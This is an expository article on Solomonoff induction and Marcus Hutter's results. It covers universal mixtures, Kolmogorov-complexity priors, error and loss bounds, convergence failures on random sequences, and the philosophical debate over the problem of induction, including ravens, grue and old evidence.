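# Marcus Hutter on Solomonoff Induction and Universal Sequence Prediction

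## Predicting a sequence whose source is unknown

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue when nobody knows what process produces it. It averages the predictions of every explanation that can be written as a computer program, giving longer explanations less weight. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American researcher who trained as a physicist, published the first version in 1960. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who worked in Switzerland and later at the Australian National University, began working on the theory in the late 1990s and proved limits on how many more mistakes the method makes than a predictor that knows the process. Hutter also holds that the method essentially solves the philosophical problem of induction, the question of what justifies conclusions from past experience, and has built a theory of intelligent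 agents on it. No computer can run the method exactly, so it serves as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### Forecasts, labels and curves as sequences

Symbols from a finite alphabet arrive one at a time. Before each arrival, a predictor receives all the symbols so far and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, lists some familiar cases: continuing 1, 4, 9, 16 in an intelligence test, forecasting tomorrow's share prices from old charts, and estimating the probability that the sun will not rise tomorrow after it has risen every day for 5,000 years.

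Other learning problems can also be rewritten as sequence prediction. Suppose e-mails x₁, x₂, … have labels c₁, c₂, … that mark each as spam or not, and a new e-mail needs a label. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write the labelled examples as a sequence, x₁c₁x₂c₂…xₙcₙ, append the new item xₙ₊₁, and predict what comes next. Regression, which fits a curve to data points, works the same way with function values in place of labels. The predictor never writes down the curve, but it can predict the curve's height at any point appended to the sequence. Weather records and stock prices need only be put in chronological order. Rewriting a problem this way doesn't make the prediction easy, and Rathmanner and Hutter grant that the usual formulations of classification may be more intuitive.

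They stop at prediction for a practical reason. They argue that the past is fixed, and that a model of it matters because it helps people forecast and so decide what to do. They admit that not everyone will accept this view of science. The claim that prediction is a general problem is fairly safe, though. Sterkenburg's critical account of the approach, *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), also treats sequence prediction as a very general setting, to the extent that other learning problems can be coded into it.

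The true source of the sequence is the *environment*, μ. Formally, μ is a probability distribution. The probability that the sequence begins with the string x is μ(x), and the probability that the symbol a follows x is μ(a|x) = μ(xa)/μ(x). A fair coin is an environment in which each side has probability 1/2 regardless of earlier tosses. A deck of cards in a fixed order is an environment in which the next card always has probability 1. The symbols may depend on one another in any way. An *informed predictor* knows μ and uses its probabilities directly, so it is the standard of comparison for predictors that do not know μ.

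### Averaging over candidate sources

A Bayesian who does not know μ starts with a class of candidate distributions and gives each candidate ν a positive *weight* w_ν, its probability before any data arrive. The weights add up to at most 1. The *Bayes mixture* is the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x),

and the prediction for the next symbol is ξ(a|x) = ξ(xa)/ξ(x). After the string x, Bayes' rule changes the weight of ν to w_ν ν(x)/ξ(x). Candidates that gave the data a high probability gain weight at the expense of the others. The prediction ξ(a|x) is then the average of the candidates' own predictions under these updated weights, so nobody has to decide which candidate is the true one.

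Take two candidates: a source that always produces 1, and a fair coin. Each gets weight 1/2. Before any data the mixture gives a first 1 the probability 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4. Now five 1s arrive. The first source gave that string probability 1 and the coin gave it 1/32, so

ξ(11111) = 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/32 = 33/64.

The updated weight of "always 1" is (1/2)/(33/64) = 32/33, which leaves 1/33 for the coin. The probability of another 1 is therefore 32/33 · 1 + 1/33 · 1/2 = 65/66. If a 0 turns up, the weight of "always 1" drops to zero and the mixture predicts like a fair coin from then on.

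The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them: ξ(x) ≥ w_ν ν(x) for every string x and every candidate ν. This property is called *dominance*. In the example, it guarantees that ξ(11111) is at least 1/2, because the source "always 1" has weight 1/2 and gives the string probability 1. If the true environment is among the candidates, the probability the mixture gives the actual data is at least the true probability times that environment's weight. Hutter derives his bounds on errors and losses from this, and most of the later theory depends on it.

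The example also shows how much the predictions depend on the choice of candidates and their starting weights. If "always 1" had started with a weight of 1/1,000, five 1s would have raised it to only about 3 per cent, and it would have taken ten to bring it level with the coin. More data can make up for a low starting weight, but not for a missing candidate. If the source really alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, the mixture settles on the coin after the second symbol and predicts 1/2 for ever.

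Bayes' rule does not determine the class of candidates or their prior weights. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) reviews the usual advice, which is to choose a class that is small but contains the truth, and weights that reflect either one's beliefs or one's ignorance. He finds this advice informal and ambiguous. Giving every candidate equal weight, the classical way to represent ignorance, fails for an infinite list of candidates because equal positive weights would add up to infinity.

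### Solomonoff's class and Levin's repair

Solomonoff proposed using one enormous class of distributions for every problem and weighting its members by simplicity. The class and the weights both depend on the *universal Turing machine*. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's minimal model of a computer, with a fixed table of rules and an unlimited tape to read and write. A universal one can run any program, since it can imitate every other Turing machine from a coded description. The class consists of all distributions that some program can compute. Rathmanner and Hutter think this covers essentially every environment that science deals with, because scientific models consist of precise rules, which a program can carry out.

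Solomonoff induction measures simplicity by description length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print x. A string of one thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A typical random string of a thousand digits has high complexity because it has no description much shorter than itself. Similarly, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies a distribution ν. Choosing a different universal machine changes these lengths by at most a constant, though the constant matters in the philosophical dispute.

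The weight of ν is then 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit of description halves it. A fair coin takes few bits to describe and gets a substantial weight. A coin whose chance of heads is a patternless fraction with a thousand binary digits gets a weight of about 2^(−1000), which is tiny but still positive.

There are 2ⁿ bit strings of length n, so if each counted as a program with weight 2^(−n), every length would contribute 1 and the total would be infinite. Gács and Vitányi write in their obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (2011) that Solomonoff first dealt with this by adding an ad hoc factor that shrank the weights of longer strings. The modern definition admits only programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The weights then sum to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality.

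A deeper difficulty was that no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else, because no program can tell in general whether another program will ever finish, or whether the function it calculates is a probability distribution. A mixture over this class cannot even be approximated from below. In 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied a rigorous framework that widens the class in two ways. Its members need only be *lower semicomputable*, which means that a program can approximate their values from below, ever more closely, but without a known margin of error. They may also be *semimeasures*, which means that the probabilities of a string's possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string.

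A program can list this wider class. The *universal predictor*, M, is the mixture over the class with weights 2^(−K(ν)). M is itself lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it averages over. The class also includes every computable distribution, and M dominates them all.

### A computer that runs on coin flips

The semimeasures in the definition above arise naturally in an equivalent description of M. A universal machine reads an endless stream of fair coin flips as its program and prints symbols as it runs, never erasing any. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x.

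To turn this into a formula, take all 2^L bit strings of some large length L and treat them as equally likely. Suppose the machine prints x after reading a program p of ℓ(p) bits, and not before. It will have printed x whatever bits come afterwards, so all 2^(L−ℓ(p)) extensions of p count towards x, and p contributes a share of 2^(−ℓ(p)). Adding up the shares gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that produce an output beginning with x and would fail to do so without their last bit.

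A toy machine, far from universal, shows how the probabilities of a string's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. If the first input bit is 0, the machine prints 1s forever. If the input starts with 10, it copies all further input bits to the output. If the input starts with 11, it prints a single 1 and then nothing. The output begins with 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 7/8. It begins with 11 with probability 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, and with 10 with probability 1/16. These two continuations have a total probability of 5/8, which is 1/4 less than 7/8 because the machine prints nothing after the first 1 when the input starts with 11. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the same reason for the universal machine, where some programs print exactly the string in question and then stop, or run forever without printing anything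 else.

Normalising M makes its predictions sum to one by dividing the value for each continuation by the sum over all of them. In the toy case, the raw predictions after a first 1 are 9/14 for another 1 and 1/14 for a 0; normalised, they are 9/10 and 1/10. Solomonoff insisted on this step and, as Gács and Vitányi report, had a long technical argument about it with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay. But the normalised function is no longer lower semicomputable. Hutter normalised in his early work, arguing that the conditional probabilities used for prediction lack that property anyway, but later worked with semimeasures directly.

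A machine whose programs are all deterministic can give the same predictor as a mixture that includes random sources, because a random source is an average of deterministic ones. In the toy machine, for example, the copying rule turns random input bits into random output bits, so the programs that start with 10 together act as a fair coin with weight 1/4. Hutter states that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg cites a sharper result, that the output distributions of universal machines and the mixtures with computable weights are exactly the same set of functions.

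### Epicurus and Occam

Rathmanner and Hutter present the scheme as a way to reconcile two old rules of reasoning. The Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that if several theories fit the observations, one should keep them all. A follower gave the example of a dead body seen from far away. Poison, disease and violence are all possible causes until someone looks more closely. This rule alone offers little guidance. For example, a watch showing one o'clock fits both the theory that it is one o'clock and the theory that it is three and the watch is two hours slow. Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, in its common form is the rule of keeping only the simplest theory that fits, which means discarding rivals that the evidence has not refuted.

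The weights 2^(−K(ν)) follow Epicurus by starting every candidate theory above zero, so only the data can eliminate one. They also follow Occam, because a theory that takes ten more bits to describe than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. If both fit the data equally well, that ratio doesn't change, and the prediction relies much more on the simpler theory without discarding the other.

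Choosing a program by coin flips gives short programs an advantage, because fewer flips have to come out right. Since all bit strings of the same length are equally likely, this preference for simplicity seems to arise without being assumed. Rathmanner and Hutter take this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor. The argument is elegant, but choosing programs by coin flips already builds in some of the preference.

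### What each of them contributed

The problem goes back at least to the summer of 1956, when Solomonoff attended the Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, suggested there that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input from which a given machine computes a given output. Solomonoff offered a problem that did not seem to fit, which was to continue a sequence given its opening. McCarthy wondered whether, if a machine printed the opening and then kept printing, the rest of its output would be a reasonable continuation. According to Gács and Vitányi, the participants took the discussion no further.

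Solomonoff's 1960 report combined simplicity, prior probability and the universal computer. His longer treatment, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), set out four models of prediction, including a Bayesian scheme with priors based on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. Solomonoff was not certain that the first model was equivalent to the other three, and he wrote in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented." Kolmogorov complexity appeared in this work as an auxiliary notion. Kolmogorov reached it independently in 1963–1964 through questions about information and randomness, and drew attention to Solomonoff's priority from 1968 on. Levin defined M cleanly and proved that it dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Solomonoff used this dominance to prove in 1978 that the predictions of M converge to the true probabilities in any computable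 environment.

Solomonoff's theorem limits the squared distance between two sets of probabilities, but it does not by itself rule out M making infinitely many errors where the informed predictor makes finitely many. Hutter ruled this out in 1999, and later extended the comparison from errors to other kinds of loss and from bits to larger alphabets. The performance guarantees and the two larger claims that rest on them are largely Hutter's, though the definition of the predictor is not.

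One claim is that the scheme solves the problem of induction. Hutter argues that Solomonoff completed the Bayesian framework by settling both the model class and the prior. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, says more cautiously that Solomonoff's results "partially resolve" the problem of the prior, and Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. The other claim is that universal prediction is the right basis for a theory of agents, which Hutter developed in his AIXI model. An agent's actions change what it will observe next, so guarantees for a passive forecaster do not automatically carry over to an agent. Hutter is more cautious about this claim, writing that "unlike the induction case, victory cannot be claimed yet."

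## What Hutter proved about the predictor's errors and losses

A predictor that knows the environment μ does at least as well, on average, as one that has to learn it. Hutter's theorems bound how much worse the learning predictor can do. Nearly all of them assume that μ is one of the candidates in the mixture ξ and start from dominance, ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x), where w is the weight of μ.

### From dominance to convergence

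Draw a string x of n symbols from μ. By dominance the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) cannot exceed 1/w, so its logarithm cannot exceed ln(1/w). The expected value of this logarithm is the *relative entropy* D between μ and ξ, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another:

D = E[ln(μ(x)/ξ(x))] ≤ ln(1/w).

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so D is also a sum of n relative entropies, one for each prediction. Their sum is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is.

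It remains to get from relative entropy to ordinary prediction error. For any two distributions over the next symbol, the squared differences between their probabilities add up to no more than their relative entropy. Summing over all predictions gives the total expected squared error S, with

S ≤ D ≤ ln(1/w).

An infinite sum of nonnegative terms is finite only if the terms shrink to zero. The mixture's predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability one. With the universal weights, w is 2^(−K(μ)) and the bound becomes K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit of the shortest description of μ. The argument also covers M, although M is only a semimeasure, as long as μ is a proper probability distribution.

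Solomonoff proved this for binary sequences in 1978. In 2001 Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, simplified the proof and extended the theorem to any finite alphabet. He sorted the symbols into those to which μ assigns a higher probability than ξ does and those to which it assigns a lower one, which reduced the inequality to the known case of two symbols. Coding each symbol as a block of bits would not have been enough, because the predictor would then have to guess a whole block before seeing any of it.

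We can check the bound on the earlier example with two candidates, "always 1" and a fair coin, at weight 1/2 each. If the source is "always 1", the mixture gives the wrong symbol probability 1/4 at first, then 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. These probabilities add up to about 0.63, which is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The theorem concerns squared errors, and their sum S is only about 0.21 here. For a deterministic source, the plain sum obeys the same bound, because a prediction that gives the wrong symbols total probability p adds −ln(1 − p), which is at least p, to D.

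The bound also implies that the expected number of predictions that miss the true probability by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². For a source with a 100-bit description and ε = 0.1, that is about 6,900 predictions over the whole infinite sequence. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states the same relation as a data requirement: the predictor becomes accurate on most symbols once the observations far outnumber the description length divided by ε². In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) showed that the total error, measured by the related Hellinger distance, is also unlikely to be much larger than ln(1/w). It exceeds ln(1/w) + c with probability at most e^(−c/2), which is under 1 per cent for c = 10.

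If the source μ is outside the class but some candidate's relative entropy from μ never exceeds c, the bound grows only by c. For a coin whose bias could be any real number between 0 and 1, the bound grows with the sequence length n, but only like ½ ln n. This is because n tosses determine the bias to an accuracy of about 1/√n, and writing down a number that precisely takes about ½ log₂ n bits.

### From probabilities to errors

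Many uses of a forecast require a definite guess. Suppose each predictor guesses the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability. E_ξ and E_μ are the expected numbers of wrong guesses by the mixture and the informed predictor, respectively. Convergence alone does not determine how E_ξ compares with E_μ, because a small error in the mixture's estimate can change its guess. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.501, for example, a tiny underestimate can change the guess from 1 to 0.

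Such a flip costs little, however. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. To guess the less likely symbol, the mixture must give it at least 0.5, so both of its probabilities are off by at least 0.1 and the squared error is at least 0.02. The bad guess raises the chance of an error by 0.2. In general, a guess that raises this chance by d requires a squared error of at least d²/2. Whenever the two predictors guess differently, at least one of them is wrong, so the expected number of disagreements is at most E_ξ + E_μ. From these two facts Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, derived the error bound in 2003:

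E_ξ − E_μ ≤ S + √(4·E_μ·S + S²).

When the source is deterministic, the informed predictor makes no errors and the bound reduces to 2S. A direct argument gives a tighter bound. The mixture guesses wrong only when it gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so each error at least halves the probability it assigns to the string so far. By dominance, that probability never falls below w, so the mixture makes at most log₂(1/w) errors. With universal weights, this limit is K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest description of the source.

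With a noisy source, even the informed predictor keeps making errors forever, and the regret is of order √E_μ. Take a binary source that needs 100 bits to describe and whose likelier symbol always has probability 2/3. In a million guesses, the informed predictor makes about 333,000 errors on average, and by Hutter's bound the mixture makes at most about 9,700 more, an increase of 3 per cent. For sources whose probabilities stay away from 1/2, Hutter also gives a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, which in this example is about 2,500 extra errors. The square-root growth matters when the source's probabilities keep coming close to 1/2.

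### Losses and a game with two dice

Errors rarely cause equal losses. In one of Hutter's examples, someone chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while sunglasses give a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The umbrella is the better choice once the probability of rain exceeds 1/8, even if sunshine is still more likely.

Hutter's loss bound applies to any table of losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has the same form as the error bound, with expected losses in place of expected errors and D in place of S. Hutter shows that D is necessary by giving a small example in which the bound with S is false. The bound also requires that decisions not influence the symbols that follow, just as carrying an umbrella does not change the weather.

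Log loss allows a guarantee without any averaging. It is −log₂ p when the symbol that occurs had probability p, so the total loss on a string depends only on the probability of the whole string. As Sterkenburg points out, dominance then ensures that the mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than any candidate of weight w on every sequence, even if none of the candidates is true. On the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, which neither of the two candidates above describes, the mixture loses exactly one bit more than the coin.

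Hutter applies the general loss bound to a game with two dice, one with two black faces and four white, the other with four black and two white. In each round, a dealer uses a fixed rule to choose which die to throw, for example throwing the first whenever the corresponding digit of π is 7. A player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. A player who knows the rule can win two rounds in three on average, for an expected profit of 2/3 · $5 − $3 = $1/3 a round, while guessing at random loses an average of 50 cents a round.

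A player who bets with the universal mixture doesn't know the rule, but has a positive expected profit after at most 330 · ln 2 · K(μ) rounds. That is about 229 rounds for each bit of the rule's description, so at most about 4,600 rounds for a 20-bit rule and 23,000 for a 100-bit rule. Hutter attributes the large factor to noise. The profit to be detected is $1/3 a round, while individual results differ by $5, so the player has to see evidence for each bit of the rule many times before it stands out. Hutter admits that this explanation is not rigorous, and the true turning point may come earlier than the bound. To get a method a computer could run, Hutter would restrict the class to a finite set of computable distributions.

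### In what sense the predictor is optimal

For deterministic sources, a counting argument shows that neither a better analysis nor a better predictor could improve much on the upper bound log₂(1/w). If 2ⁿ binary sequences each begin with a different string of length n, then for any deterministic predictor, one of them has the opposite of the predicted symbol at each of the first n places. The predictor therefore makes n errors on that sequence. With equal weights of 2^(−n), the upper bound is also n.

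The noisy version replaces each fixed bit with a slightly biased coin, where the direction of each bias is unknown and unrelated to the others. Past tosses carry no information about the next one, so the equal-weight mixture always predicts 1/2. Its regret can match the error bound exactly. For an arbitrary predictor, which may change its guesses in response to the data, Hutter proves only that some source in the class makes its regret at least half the bound, and he did not know whether the factor of two could be removed. These classes are built to be hard, and under log loss or squared loss the total regret is always finite, so the general bound is far too loose for those losses.

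The mixture is also *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in one. For losses, the proof uses the fact that a predictor's expected loss under ξ equals its average expected loss across the environments, weighted as in the mixture. The mixture predictor minimises this average by construction. A rival that was never worse and sometimes better would have a lower average, which is impossible. The property also holds for errors, squared error and relative entropy, but fails for some other measures, such as absolute error.

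Pareto-optimality is a weak condition, which Hutter calls "sort of a minimal demand". Every mixture with positive weights satisfies it, including one that strongly favours complicated environments. The averaging argument also limits how much a predictor can reduce its loss in one environment by accepting more loss in another. Suppose one environment has a description ten bits shorter than another's, and so 1,024 times the weight. A predictor that accepts one extra unit of loss only in the simpler environment might reduce its loss in the more complex one by up to 1,024 units. Accepting one extra unit only in the more complex environment reduces the loss in the simpler one by at most 1/1,024 of a unit.

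All the bounds improve as an environment's weight w rises, but the weights can sum to at most 1, so giving one environment more leaves less for the others. Hutter therefore needs another argument to single out Solomonoff's weights, 2^(−K(ν)). He compares them with any weighting v that a short program can approximate from below. Such a weighting can be turned into a code that gives shorter codewords to environments with larger weights, so K(ν) is at most log₂(1/v_ν) plus a constant. Using Solomonoff's weights instead of v therefore adds at most a constant to ln(1/w) in any environment.

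This optimality holds among weightings with short programs, for a class already limited to what programs can approximate. Hutter concedes that it is "more of a bootstrap argument", because Occam's razor had already helped to justify that class. The constant may also be large compared with the bound for a simple source.

### Random sequences on which the predictor fails

Convergence with probability one allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. For example, a fair coin could in principle land heads for ever, and on that sequence the probability M assigns to heads approaches 1 instead of 1/2. Few people would call this sequence random, so one might hope that M fails only on sequences that don't seem random.

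The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf made the idea of a suspicious sequence precise in 1966. A test is a list of sets of sequences that a program can enumerate, where the nth set has probability at most 2^(−n) under the distribution μ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set on the list. For a fair coin, the sets "the first n tosses are heads" form a test, and the all-heads sequence fails it. A sequence that passes every such test is *Martin-Löf random* with respect to μ. Levin showed that a sequence is random in this sense exactly when, for some constant c, M gives every beginning of the sequence at most c times the probability that μ gives it.

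Since M can define randomness in this way, it seemed natural to expect M to converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. A standard textbook contained a proof, but Hutter found a gap in it. *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability* (Hutter, 2003) asked whether the result was true.

Hutter and Muchnik showed that convergence can fail, using a sequence constructed from M's probabilities. The nth symbol is 0 if M gives the string extended by that 0 a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. This keeps M's probability for the first n symbols at or below 2^(−n), the value for a fair coin, so the sequence satisfies Levin's condition. But the sequence still has structure that a program can approximate. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a semimeasure that predicts certain zeros in the sequence with certainty, and mixed it into M. The mixture is also a universal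 predictor, and the mixture and M cannot both converge to 1/2 on this sequence.

That left open whether some well-chosen universal predictor avoids the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, showed that every universal mixture, whatever its weights, fails to converge on some sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. They note that a mixture without this failure might have given a reason to prefer one universal mixture to another. The question remained open for universal semimeasures that are not mixtures. Kenshi Miyabe had earlier shown that M converges on every 2-random sequence, one that also passes tests by programs with access to a solution of the halting problem, so M can fail only on the narrow class of Martin-Löf random sequences that are not 2-random.

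In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extended the failure that Hutter and Muchnik proved, and one of the two that Lattimore and Hutter proved, from the fair coin to every computable distribution whose next-symbol probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1.

The exceptional sequences matter little for forecasting, because their total probability is zero. Hutter and Muchnik also averaged over a narrower class to build a predictor that converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences. A program can approximate this predictor from below, but it does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, and nobody had found its convergence rate when Lattimore and Hutter wrote.

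### When only some of the symbols are predictable

A gap that matters more in practice concerns sequences that are only partly regular. In 00 11 00 00 11, for example, every second bit repeats the one before it, while the first bit of each pair is arbitrary. A child would soon predict the repeats, but the convergence theorem does not apply if no computable distribution generates the first bits. The same problem arises in classification, where a simple rule may link images to labels although no simple distribution describes the images. In his 2009 list of open problems, Hutter included the question of whether M learns to predict the regular part of such sequences.

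When only some bits of a sequence are predictable, whether the predictor learns them depends on normalisation, which hardly matters elsewhere in the theory. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane considered any computable rule that sometimes predicts the next bit and otherwise abstains. If the rule is always right when it predicts, the normalised predictor's probability for those bits converges to 1. The unnormalised M's probability can fail to converge to 1 even on repeated bits, because on some such sequences M keeps assigning substantial probability to the output stopping.

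The failure affects the probabilities M assigns more than the symbols it predicts, because normalising cannot change which symbol has the larger value. Both the normalised and unnormalised versions therefore eventually predict the repeated bits correctly.

The 2011 proof gave no rate of convergence and relied on an unpublished result learned through private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could find no public version of that result. They derived rates by a different method, treating prediction as a game between two players who gradually raise the values of their semimeasures. For a pattern that a k-bit program can check, the squared probabilities of the wrong bit have a finite sum, at most of order k⁴ · 2^(2k). The sum of the unsquared probabilities can grow without limit, though slowly. This rules out a suggestion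 by Lattimore and colleagues that the unsquared sum might be bounded by a multiple of the pattern's complexity.

A bound that grows exponentially with k is far weaker than the K(μ) ln 2 of the main theorem. Even a 20-bit pattern gives a factor of about a trillion, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound is possible. For classifiers that run within a fixed computable time limit, they prove a polynomial bound of order k³ log⁴ k for the squared errors. Their example is a program that separates black-and-white films from colour ones. This rule is easy to learn even though any realistic distribution over films would be very complex, and the new bound depends only on the rule. The sum of the unsquared errors can still grow without limit, even when the correct label is always 0.

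Hutter's 2003 paper had already suggested avoiding the difficulty by treating the inputs as given and assigning probabilities only to the labels. The error bounds then hold for any sequence of inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov likewise find that the plain sum stays bounded for a version of universal probability that takes the inputs as given.

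## Whether universal induction solves the problem of induction

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the problem of induction its classic form. Conclusions from experience seem to assume that the future will resemble the past, but the only evidence for that assumption is that it has held so far, so the argument is circular. Rathmanner and Hutter claim that Solomonoff solved the problem of inductive reasoning in much the same sense as classical logic solves the problem of deductive reasoning. Logic lets us derive theorems from axioms that somebody has to supply. Bayes' rule similarly lets us derive beliefs from a prior, and Solomonoff supplied a prior that suits every problem.

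They add that the method does not assume that the future resembles the past. Once M has seen a string x of n symbols, its expected future error is at most about (K(μ|x) + K(n)) ln 2, where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that specifies μ given x as input. Suppose a camera repeatedly sends the same image, which takes a million bits to describe. Before the first image, the bound on the total error is about 700,000. After one image, a short program that repeats it specifies everything to come, and the bound drops to a small constant. If the source were about to switch to something unrelated, K(μ|x) would stay large, and so would the bound.

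The theorem still requires the environment to be computable. Sterkenburg regards this as an inductive assumption like any other, though a very broad one, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are." Hutter replies that nobody has found an incomputable physical system. He also argues that M does almost as well as any computable predictor even in an incomputable environment, because its log-loss guarantee holds on every sequence. Sterkenburg compares this kind of argument to one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave up on proving that induction will succeed and tried to show that it succeeds if any method does.

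### Confirming that all ravens are black

Much of Hutter's case consists of puzzles that trouble other Bayesian methods. The main one concerns universal statements such as "all ravens are black". Suppose ravens are sampled at random, an unknown proportion θ of them is black, and every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, as Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed for such problems. The probability that the first n ravens are all black is then the average of θⁿ, which is 1/(n+1). Dividing 1/(n+k+1) by 1/(n+1) gives the probability that the next k ravens are black after n black ones:

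(n+1)/(n+k+1).

Under a uniform prior on θ, after 1,000 black ravens the probability that the next ten are all black is 99 per cent, but the probability that the next million are all black is only 0.1 per cent. This probability tends to zero as the number of further ravens grows. The statement that all ravens are black has probability zero however many black ravens are observed, because the prior gives no weight to the exact value θ = 1.

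The philosopher Patrick Maher proposed to avoid this by assuming a finite number of ravens. Rathmanner and Hutter reply with an example in which there are a million ravens and an observer has seen 1,000, all black. Under Maher's model, the observer should assign a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, again about 0.1 per cent, to all ravens being black. They find this unacceptable because people confidently accept the generalisation after seeing a tiny fraction of all ravens.

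Putting half of the prior weight on θ = 1 works better. The probability that all ravens are black is then (n+1)/(n+2) after n black ravens, or 99 per cent after 100, and a single white raven returns the predictions to Laplace's. But this prior favours one hypothesis, and someone might equally want to confirm that no ravens are black or that a die is fair. No prior can give positive weight to every real number, because there are too many for the weights to have a finite sum. The universal prior gives positive weight to every computable θ, which covers any value a scientist is likely to propose.

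M does not require the assumption of random sampling. In any computable environment where all ravens are black, the probability it assigns to that generalisation tends to 1 almost surely. But the convergence is slow, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*. A program can print black ravens up to observation N and then a white one, and its weight is roughly 2^(−K(N)). Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so a little weight always remains on a white raven in the distant future. The probability M assigns to the generalisation being false therefore shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

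Predictions about the next raven improve much faster. After n black ravens, the probability M assigns to the next one being non-black is of order 2^(−K(n)), which for most n is no more than about 1/n. Oddly, this probability rises again whenever n has a short description, so it is higher after 1,000,000 black ravens than after 982,093. Hutter defends this by pointing to processes that change at simple numbers, such as software that people expected to fail on 1 January 2000. An observer who has lost count would also average over many values of n, which smooths out the peaks.

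### Grue, old evidence and changes of scale

The program that switches from black to white at observation N resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two generalisations predict different colours for emeralds found after the date. The universal prior favours green emeralds only if the chosen machine makes "green" the shorter description. A program for "grue" has to contain the date if the machine has green and blue built in, but Goodman pointed out that a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need the date to define "green". A universal machine with those two colours built in would likewise make "grue" the shorter description.

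Hutter's answer to the problem of old evidence depends less on the machine. Albert Einstein's theory of general relativity, completed in 1915, explained a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Bayesians disagree about what prior to give a theory that nobody had thought of when the evidence came in, and about whether such evidence can support it. In Solomonoff's scheme, every computable theory has a weight from the start, even if nobody has thought of it yet, so old data can support it just as new data would. A theory that has the observations written into it gains little, because its description is about as long as a description of the observations themselves. This works for an ideal reasoner who starts with all theories, but a physicist with a new theory would still have to estimate its complexity, which no program can calculate in general.

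The universal prior also depends less on the choice of scale than a uniform prior does. A uniform prior over θ gives the range below 1/4 a probability of 1/4. A uniform prior over √θ gives the same range a probability of 1/2, because √θ is then below 1/2. So a prior that is uniform over θ is not uniform over √θ. Hutter shows that any simple change of scale like this one changes the universal weights by at most a constant factor.

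### When a black raven counts against the rule

The French philosopher Jean Nicod held that seeing a black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. This principle, *Nicod's criterion*, leads to a paradox that Carl Hempel made famous. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple is an instance of the second statement, so by Nicod's criterion it supports that statement. It must then also support the claim that all ravens are black, even though an apple seems irrelevant to the color of ravens.

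In 2011 Rathmanner and Hutter accepted this conclusion and tried to show that it is harmless. They argued that each thing that is neither black nor a raven adds negligible support, far less than a black raven does, because such things are so common. They expected M to behave this way but conceded that nobody had proved it.

Leike and Hutter instead reject Nicod's criterion. The statistician I. J. Good had already given a counterexample with two possible worlds. One contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and the other contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. If both worlds are equally probable beforehand and a bird drawn at random turns out to be a black raven, the probability that all ravens are black drops from 50 to about 9 per cent, because drawing a black raven is about ten times as likely in the second world.

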